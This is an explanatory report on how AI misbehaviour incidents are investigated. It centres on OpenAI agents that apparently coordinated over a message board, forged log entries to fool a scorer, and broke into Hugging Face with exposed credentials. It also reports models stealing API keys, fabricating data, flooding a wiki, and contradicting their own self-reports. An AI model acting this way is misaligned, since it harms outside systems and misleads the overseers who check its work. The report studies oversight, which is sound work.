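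A general question such as "What's going on?" also often produced a different answer from a direct question about the internet. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it took back the admission and answered that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Since the answers contradicted each other, they could not all be honest reports of what it believed.

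Other methods examine the model's internal activity while it works, to try to avoid relying on self-reports. Anthropic used one tool that describes this activity in ordinary language and another that measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure that it was in a simulation than it claimed. But the first tool's descriptions can include fabricated details and the second tool produces only single words, so they are weak evidence that a model lied. Anthropic says it still trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

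A model's account is most useful when something else in the log confirms it. When questioned, Gemini wrote that it had hidden its actions. The log contains both the replaced file and the report that omitted the replacement, so the confession adds little. Nothing in the log confirmed Claude's confession in the Keeper case.

A model's account can also show what it was able to understand. Early in the PyPI run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". This makes it hard to argue that the model didn't understand that such an attack was wrong, but it doesn't establish that the model knew it was on the real internet. The runs in which researchers changed the evidence are more informative on that question than anything the model wrote about itself.

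## The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case in which outsiders examined a developer's logs. OpenAI publicly accepted on 21 July that its agents had carried out the attack, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The inquiry therefore didn't have to settle who was responsible. It is valuable because the investigators published in detail how they checked the logs, what they missed and what they had agreed not to examine.

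Separate records at Hugging Face and OpenAI had already linked the attack to OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, while investigating an alert of its own, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server.

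### The terms

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. OpenAI (2026) announced the investigation on 29 July and said that it would inform the company's own technical report. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI didn't pay them but gave them free use of its models, and they used about $400,000 worth.

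Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI in advance:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
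5. Did they actively conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

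OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read date from 7 July or later. They saw one earlier transcript, from 26 June, in which an agent comes across other agents already exchanging messages.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general terms of the inquiry. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description in the text. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

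### How the attack developed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret text. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone.

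On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on a server that the agents used to install software. Other agents found it and replied, turning part of the server into a message board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the secret text for any task without solving it. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way, so they began looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text.

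Some agents were trying to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

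### The evidence and how much of it was missing

The investigators recovered over 70,000 messages and files from a copy of the message board. They also had about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the full reasoning. Different systems had recorded the board and the transcripts, so the investigators could check one against the other. A message on the board should match an action in some agent's transcript.

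However, both records came from OpenAI, and the investigators could request data but not search the company's systems. OpenAI told them the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

The first transcripts were a poor basis for conclusions about the whole attack. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts for the first two visits, having searched for signs of intrusion such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities used. Such a search is more likely to find agents whose part in the attack is already apparent, so these transcripts can't show what share of agents took part.

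To find out how much was missing from the transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript. That sample was too small to be precise, since three out of 15 is compatible with coverage anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15, then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack. It concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

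The investigators had already asked for broader data on 3 August, but said they could continue without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose that option because assembling the data would take substantial extra time. But after the coverage test, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a plain text search for the message board's address.

| | First two visits | Third visit |
|---|---|---|
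| Transcripts | About 285 | About 1,300, including the first set |
| How OpenAI selected them | Indicators of intrusion | Address of the message board |
| Random messages traced to an author | 3 of 15 about the attack, later 6 | 99 of 100 on any subject |
| Estimated share of activity covered | Roughly 30% of the attack | Just over 90% of the message board |

In the final test, an AI agent found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages and the probable author of six more. The report's breakdown of those six adds up to seven, so one of its counts is slightly wrong. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The transcripts preserve less of that activity, because some end early and others lost passages when an agent's computer was reset.

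The sample does not quite support "well over 95%", because with one author missing out of 100, the true share could be as low as about 94.6%. The investigators had also told the AI agent to keep trying different methods when it failed to find an author, which probably made false matches more likely.

The test has a more basic limitation. It measures only coverage of the message board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both records. The investigators also found agents exchanging information elsewhere on the same server and through outside services. They believe that little of the relevant communication took place in those other places, but they had no complete copy of those exchanges to sample.

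The board's contents could also have changed before anyone copied them. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the server. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and fail, and thought it unlikely that any agent had materially altered the record. But they couldn't rule it out, because they had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents took control of more of OpenAI's systems.

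### Working out when things happened

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but didn't show when each action happened, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct this with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated when each action happened from moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for instance by checking the date on its computer. They assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced.

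To test the method, the investigators hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. But known times tend to occur close together, so the test shows little about how accurate the method is over long stretches without one.

The investigators then asked OpenAI for 20 exact times to compare with their own. Ten were for moments when the agent had seen the time, and the investigators' times for these were correct to within seconds. The other ten were for actions in between, and the investigators' estimates for these were correct to within a few minutes. This is a useful check against an outside source, but ten good estimates can't rule out larger errors in up to about a quarter of cases.

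Timing errors of a few minutes hardly affect an account of a four-day attack, but they matter more for claims about which agent did something first. One apparently falsified log entry appeared to predate the message board, and the investigators concluded that the transcript's time or order was wrong, or that the entry wasn't falsified.

### The findings and their uncertainty

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The first figure appears more reliable, because a text search for the board's address is enough to identify those agents. The second depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, classified the transcripts, and the report gives no error rate for that classification. It also depends on a broad definition of taking part, which included searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials. A stricter definition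 would give a lower number.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. This shows how agents behaved once they were in contact with others that were already cheating. It isn't an estimate of how often the model attacks outsiders, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and most of them don't appear in the data.

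Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the intended task. Developers had argued that agents in Irregular's misconfigured tests thought they had permission, and this finding makes that argument harder to make here. But the investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts, all from the first, selected dataset. Even if they checked 30 and found no such agent, up to about 10% of the agents in that dataset could have believed the attack was permitted.

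In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents also falsified their own logs by recording a command or result that differed from the real one. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool a scorer they imagined, and the investigators found no sign that the agents had tampered with the reasoning itself. Sealing the logs wouldn't expose this kind of falsification, but a second log written by a system the agents couldn't reach might.

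The 7% figure is probably too low. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries, and the investigators found them only on their third visit. They then ran a search designed to find such entries, but it still missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. If that search had caught 80% of the cases with no false alarms, for example, the true number of cases would be 120.

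A more thorough falsification might leave no trace in a transcript. The investigators thought it unlikely that this had happened, because they would then have expected to find some attempts of intermediate sophistication, and they found none. The argument is reasonable, but it relies partly on searches that had already missed simpler cases.

The results also depended considerably on the definition used. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and the share rose to around 50% under looser definitions that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. A separate search for agents that had considered alerting a person to the misconduct produced ten hits, but only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

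### Using one of the models involved to examine the logs

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although it had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on it, and the rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

The investigators had little choice but to use AI. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and a person reading at normal speed would need roughly 150 hours to finish one of three million tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only parts of it. The model made mistakes that took them some time to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts.

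More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was examining. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

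Wijk and colleagues found no specific instance of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have noticed one. They warn that its summaries may have made the agents look less deceptive than they were, which would favour the developer, or better coordinated, which would favour its accusers. A model from another company might have described the agents less sympathetically, but tests of correlated errors among AI judges suggest that it could easily have made some of the same mistakes.

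The investigators also couldn't query the internal research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it meant that nobody could rerun the model with one condition changed. The investigators concluded that the impossible tasks had contributed to the misbehaviour, and the agents' reasoning supports this, but they couldn't test how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face if every task had been solvable.

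### How OpenAI's own report compares

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day. The report drew on the outside inquiry, but the investigators had neither seen it nor agreed to check it. Agreement between the two is therefore not fully independent confirmation.

OpenAI's report covers much of what the inquiry left out. Agents in training began leaving each other notes on the same server in May, and some had reached the internet by the end of the month. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents overloaded the server on 4 July, and OpenAI then discovered they had gained administrator rights. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before the new message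 board appeared.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these events and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The events bear directly on OpenAI's responsibility, and the public knows about them mainly from OpenAI because the outside investigators had agreed not to assess the company's response.

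OpenAI also reports that it had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that some of this training took place while the earlier message board and internet access existed. This may help explain why agents found both again so quickly in July. At OpenAI's request, the investigators considered whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. Their remit did not include how training had contributed, which looks more significant given what OpenAI reports about that training.

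The two reports differ on three points:

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face credentials found on 10 July | Two that worked | 14, on accounts with write access |
| Main reason for the attack | To learn how the scorer worked | To solve the test tasks |
| Messages from before 6 July | Erased, according to OpenAI, when it replaced the server | OpenAI preserved the old server's storage |

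The difference over credentials doesn't change the overall story. It could have a simple explanation, such as one agent testing only two of the 14, but OpenAI writes that the agent had confirmed write access for the associated accounts.

The difference over motive matters more because deceiving a scorer sounds worse than trying too hard to finish a task. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and interest in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive for around 60% and solutions or transcripts as the main motive for roughly 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully and believed that the two motives were often hard to separate. The evidence favours the investigators' explanation, but it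 also shows that many agents had the motive OpenAI describes.

The investigators were more definite about the motive for the attack in a statement to Fortune than in their report. In the report, they wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the scorer worked. In the statement, quoted by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, they said that the main reason was "to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it". A developer disputing the finding could fairly point out that the investigators left out "seemed" in the statement.

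Some of the June messages may still exist in the preserved storage. They could show how the agents' cooperation developed before the period the investigators could study. The investigators saw no message board activity from between 26 June and 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt. Wijk and colleagues summarise it, writing that it clearly allowed using only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI can't easily blame unclear instructions if this summary is accurate, but outsiders can't judge the wording for themselves.

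### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics objected that three people had too little time and that OpenAI had drawn the scope too narrowly. In their view, the most important questions were how the agents had learned to cooperate and why OpenAI had failed to stop them, and the investigators could pursue neither. Some argued that the investigators should have refused to continue without the earlier transcripts. Others said no report should be called independent if the company under investigation can edit it and decide whether the investigators get access next time. Several wanted a permanent investigator with a legal right to the evidence.

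The redactions give these objections some support. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators had to paraphrase other passages, and in some places they weren't sure what the original passage meant. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. It suggested changes to emphasis and tone, and the investigators made edits in response.

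The investigators write that they were conscious their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher without that concern, so the facts the report gives against OpenAI are more reliable than its emphasis.

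In their defence, the investigators argue that early, voluntary access produced knowledge that would otherwise not exist outside the company. OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, let them question nine of its researchers and twice invited them back. It also raised the limit on how much text they could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, they would have had less than a third of the relevant agent activity and would not have known about the falsified entries.

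The same history also supports the critics, because every extension of the inquiry needed OpenAI's consent. The investigators could report a gap in the data, which evidently helped persuade OpenAI to fill it, but they couldn't force OpenAI to do so. OpenAI never agreed to extend the inquiry to its training, its safeguards or its response to the early warnings.

Those limits also make the inquiry less useful to OpenAI in court. The company can cite it as outside evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. But California's case depends largely on what OpenAI knew about its models and how well it had isolated its tests, and the investigators had agreed not to examine either.

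## Who investigates: developers, invited evaluators, auditors and public bodies

Whoever runs an investigation decides whether the accused developer can correct the findings before anyone else reads them. In the wholesaler's case, suppose the investigator never saw the engineer's instruction to use any password the agent found. A developer that reads the draft can point out the missing instruction, but one that first learns of the finding from the news can do so only after customers have reacted.

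The table compares four arrangements. AI has no established accident board, so the last column describes the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft accidents.

| | Developer investigates itself | Evaluator invited by the developer | Auditor hired by the developer | Accident board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the investigator | The developer | The developer | The developer, within any legal limits | The law |
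| Who pays | The developer | Varies: the Hugging Face investigators got free use of OpenAI's models but no fee | The developer | The public |
| Who controls access and publication | The developer | The developer, within agreed terms | The contract, unless a law overrides it | The board |
| Reply before publication | The developer writes the report | By agreement | By contract | Companies involved can submit proposed findings |
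| Who settles a disagreement | The developer's own staff | Nobody | Nobody, unless a law names someone | The board, which can reconsider its report |

### OpenAI's rules for investigating itself

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on earlier cases. The framework sets out a procedure for handling misalignment, OpenAI's term for behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a possible case, and senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The employee can also ask for public disclosure, but ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that technical staff make the decision.

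OpenAI's reporting framework has three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little more work, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying outsiders, have no fixed timetable, although they are the most likely to end in a dispute. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on this third track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

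The first six reports contain admissions of behaviour that an outsider would have struggled to establish. In one case, a user asked a model for earnings figures. ITPro reports that the model searched for exposed API keys, which are passwords for software services, and used them without authorisation. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had requested. In another case, a model had worked out an answer about lake sizes. When the user asked for a source, the model uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.

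The reports also show that a company can take months to disclose an incident when nobody else is checking. The earliest case dates from October 2025, about eleven months before publication, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said the six cases were an initial set that did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents the framework covers, and warned against using them to judge how often misalignment occurs. That warning is sound because OpenAI chose the cases, but it leaves readers with no way to estimate the rate.

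A developer that investigates itself has no outside finding to answer. Outsiders, such as the owners of the API keys, may still want a reply, and if the company refuses an employee's request for disclosure, the employee may have nowhere else to take it. OpenAI says it wants to write more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until it does, the company that runs the model also investigates the model's conduct and decides whether to tell the public. Some safety researchers doubted beforehand that a voluntary framework would be enough, according to Fortune (2026).

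### What METR asked for, and what an invitation provides

Days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, in-depth investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, using internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In those incidents, agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping test environments or fabricating results.

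METR wants an investigation to establish what the agent did, how its reasoning changed, which safeguards were on, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. To answer these questions, investigators would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
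- read complete transcripts or use the original test environments
- interview the developer's staff
- run classifiers over the training data to see how often similar incidents occurred during training

METR adds that the most thorough investigations would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train a model again, and see whether the behaviour changes. This is similar to rerunning a task with one sentence changed in the prompt, but retraining would cost far more.

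The Hugging Face inquiry fell well short of this list because its investigators could not run the internal research model or examine its training. Being able to run the model will matter more if transcripts become less informative. Fortune reports that OpenAI's own tests of its newer model Astra found that the chain of thought can now reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. The Decoder's account of METR's proposal mentions no rule on who pays, whether the developer may reply before publication, or who settles disagreements. An invited evaluator has to negotiate these points case by case with the company it will examine.

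The right to reply and the right to redact are easy to confuse in such negotiations. A right to reply lets a developer add its answer to a finding so that readers can weigh the two, while a right to redact lets it remove the evidence readers would need to do so. OpenAI had the right to redact in the Hugging Face inquiry.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps to slow AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Several other executives backed them, according to The Korea Times. The first step is to embed outside evaluators in the laboratories. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator already inside when something goes wrong doesn't have to ask for transcripts from an earlier period, which the Hugging Face investigators mostly lacked. But a company can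 withdraw such a pledge, so an embedded evaluator with an unwelcome finding would still depend on the company's goodwill.

### Auditors and the rules that apply to them

An auditor checks a company against a standard and signs an opinion, usually for a fee. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that in most audits of algorithms by outside firms, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work under professional codes and inspectors that AI auditors mostly lack.

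Some existing rules call for independence but define it only loosely. New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Its definition of an independent auditor covers the auditor's ties to the company but not the auditor's software or whether anyone could have altered the records. The UK government's risk-management toolkit of September 2026 recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team", which would include colleagues from other departments.

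Two California bills from 2025 tried to regulate auditors. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also accept reports of misconduct by auditors. That might help a developer whose auditor had taken money from a rival, but it would help less if the auditor had misread a log, since an honest mistake isn't misconduct. An early version of SB 813 had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. Under a scheme like that, a developer could lose its legal protection because of an adverse finding, so a way to appeal would matter much more than it does when a report only harms the company's reputation.

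On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. If a signatory replaced its auditor because it disliked the findings, nobody could sue it for breaking the accord. An auditor or developer who was treated unfairly couldn't rely on the accord either.

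Britain's Financial Reporting Council reviewed the country's six largest audit firms and found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of its audits. A developer facing an adverse opinion from an auditor that used an AI tool should therefore ask for the tool's error rates, as it would for any other monitor.

### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol replaces the yes-or-no question of whether an auditor is independent with three grades from 0 to 3. One is their evidence scale, on which an ordinary log from the developer's servers gets a 1. The other two cover the people who control the audit and the software used to carry it out:

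| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the model under audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model version, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same company | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company hires and pays | At most a cloud provider |
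| 3 | A regulator or other third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | Nothing learned from data, for instance because an ordinary program makes the important checks |

If a company won't disclose which models it uses, the software grade can't exceed 1. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because someone seeking an undeserved clean opinion needs to defeat only one safeguard. The protocol has seven steps, from listing the agents and their permissions to publishing the grades with the opinion. A named person with the authority to withhold the opinion must sign it.

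To show why shared software matters, the paper calculates how often a second reviewer catches a fault that the first one missed. The formula is:

c = 1 − [γ + (1 − γ)q²] / p

Here p is each reviewer's overall chance of missing a fault, γ is the chance that both miss it for a shared reason, and q is the chance that a reviewer misses it when there is no shared reason. The share of one reviewer's missed faults that the other catches is c. Suppose p is 10% and nine-tenths of the misses have a shared cause, as might happen if both reviewers run on the same model. Then γ is 0.09, q is about 0.011, and c is about 9.9%. If the company's internal audit team reports only 60% of what its software catches, it reports 5.9% of the missed faults (0.6 × 9.9%).

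In the same model, an outside firm that uses the audited company's model family and reports 90% of what it catches does only slightly better, at 8.9%. An internal team with different software and attested records reports at least 51.6% of every kind of fault considered. This suggests that a company could gain more by changing the auditor's software than by hiring an outsider. But the inputs were chosen rather than measured, and the paper warns against quoting the results as expected detection rates for real systems. The 5.9% figure, for example, ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible inputs.

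Taiko Toeda, of the Tokyo company MOBIUS, reran the calculations in Ghanem and Al-Bander's paper from its published code and sent them a comment. They had argued that adding more reviewers built on similar software soon stops helping, because none of them can detect certain faults. Toeda pointed out that their data covers only pairs of reviewers and fits more than one explanation. If some faults are undetectable to every reviewer, nine reviewers would all miss about 4.6% of faults. If faults instead vary gradually in difficulty, the same data implies that nine reviewers would all miss only about 0.9%. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires tests with at least three reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the point in their revised paper and now treat 4.6% as an upper limit.

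Joel Hillier, of the verification company Certisyn, published a second response, in which he graded his own company's records. Ghanem and Al-Bander reply that this is self-review, whatever grade the company awards itself. They are more positive about a test in which Certisyn's instrument raised no false flags on 60 clean cases, because their own protocol's calculations measure only the faults an audit misses, not false findings. This is a serious gap, since a developer disputing a finding is worried about being wrongly accused. With only 60 cases, though, the true false-flag rate could still be almost 5%. The revised protocol calls for a false-flag rate wherever someone has measured one, but none of its seven steps gives the audited company a chance to answer before the opinion is signed.

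The paper does not grade the Hugging Face inquiry, but its scales can be applied to it. The inquiry gets at most a 2 for control, because the investigators belonged to separate organisations but had no enforceable right of access. It gets a 1 for evidence, because the transcripts and the copy of the message board came from OpenAI's own systems.

The software grade depends on the finding. The count of agents on the message board came from a text search. The search uses none of the models the agents ran on, so only the evidence limits that finding's overall grade to 1. The count of attackers came from a classification by GPT-5.6 Sol, and for the few attacking agents that ran on the same model, the software grade is close to 0. If another company's model repeated the classification, the finding's overall grade would rise to 1. A higher grade would require records that OpenAI could not have altered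 without being noticed.

A finding can get a low grade on these scales and still be true. For example, OpenAI accepted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a company has little reason to admit that falsely. The scales don't take such admissions into account, so they are more useful for findings that the developer disputes or that clear the developer.

### How an accident board separates causes from blame

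Several public bodies already examine AI misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute reports on its own tests, California's attorney general can sue, and the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. An accident board would instead explain an incident without deciding who was liable.

Aviation has the best-known version. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and states that apportioning blame or liability is not its purpose. In the United States, several rules put this into practice:

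- The NTSB is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines. It can demand evidence and recommend changes, but it can't fine anyone or change the rules itself.
- Companies whose products or staff were involved can join the investigation and supply technical experts. Lawyers and insurers' representatives can't take part.
- Those companies can submit their own proposed findings before the board votes on the probable cause.
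- Federal law bars the board's report from being used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The factual reports of individual investigators can be used, so a court has the facts but must reach its own conclusion about fault.

A company that disagrees with the result can ask the NTSB to reconsider by presenting new evidence or showing that a finding was wrong. A court is unlikely to hear an appeal. In *Joshi v. NTSB* (2015), a federal appeals court held that it couldn't review an accident report because the report itself had no legal consequences. The lack of an appeal is tolerable because the report's consequences are limited.

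International cases have a more formal right of reply. The investigating country sends its draft to the other countries involved, which normally have 60 days to comment. It must then either amend the report or, if they ask, append their comments. But Ethiopia's final report on the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX did not append the NTSB's comments. The NTSB, which thought the draft said too little about the crew's actions, published them on its own website. Readers could then compare the two accounts, but nobody had the authority to decide between them.

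An AI accident board could examine matters that a developer would exclude from a voluntary inquiry. In the Hugging Face case, it could have asked how training contributed and why OpenAI resumed the tests after the first warnings. It could also carry out a single investigation where several companies now investigate separately, as they did after Irregular's misconfigured tests. With access to all four companies' messages and network settings, a board would have had a better chance of resolving their conflicting accounts. Engineers might also speak more freely to an investigator whose conclusions can't be used in a damages claim.

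Aviation also offers an alternative to letting the developer redact the report. US law stops the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings but lets it publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. An AI board could treat a model's chain of thought the same way, deciding which passages the public needs and which to keep confidential.

The first objection is that a board can't investigate an incident nobody has reported. An airline can't overlook a crash, but Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January. AI incidents are also harder to count than crashes. A board given METR's 44 cases would need a rule for choosing which deserved months of work.

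The evidence is less standardised too. Regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders that save a specified set of measurements and survive a crash, but AI companies decide what their harnesses record. A board investigating an incident might get a log with missing commands and no second account to compare it with. Rules on what to record would probably have to come before the board, or it would spend much of its time establishing what happened.

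RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study of the NTSB, warned that companies that supply experts to an investigation face a conflict of interest if they also expect to be sued over the accident. An AI investigation board would probably depend even more on the accused company, because few people outside a developer understand its training process or can run its models.

Finally, barring the report from court protects the developer but somewhat disadvantages anyone it has harmed. In the wholesaler's case, the supplier that lost its table of orders has no access to the model's reasoning, and a board's analysis might be the best explanation it gets. The American rule would let the supplier use the investigators' facts in court, but not the board's conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise if the facts include the relevant parts of the log, but the supplier gains very little if the board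 keeps those parts confidential.

An AI board seems most useful for incidents that involve several companies or that a developer would prefer to explain on its own. A regulator or court would still have to decide whether the developer broke the law. Others may also assign blame even if the board does not. NTSB reports, for example, name a probable cause, and newspapers will usually treat a company named there as guilty.

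### Findings by people who never saw the logs

Researchers sometimes find misbehaviour without the developer's help, because agents leave traces on other people's systems. In September 2026 a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) notes that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

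That history is good evidence of what the agents posted, because someone other than OpenAI kept it and the researchers could check it without OpenAI's help. It doesn't show the agents' instructions or reasoning, and it doesn't by itself prove which company's agents did the posting. OpenAI largely settled that last question a day after the report appeared, when it acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

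OpenAI disputed only whether it should have told anyone. Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki and chose not to disclose it. According to CNA, the company answered that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The first reason relies on a narrow definition of a security incident, since agents can misuse someone else's website without breaking into it. Outsiders cannot easily assess the second, because only OpenAI could compare the new episode in detail with the old ones.

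OpenAI then moved away from this defence. It wrote on X that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The framework followed on 16 September and covers conduct short of a security breach. CNA also reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after third parties made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

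A broader claim has less evidence to support it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, and that researchers then said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites. The article doesn't list the sites or include a response from OpenAI. To test the claim, someone would need the sites' addresses, the posts or files found at each site, and the reason for linking them to OpenAI. The company could then check its own transcripts for the same addresses.

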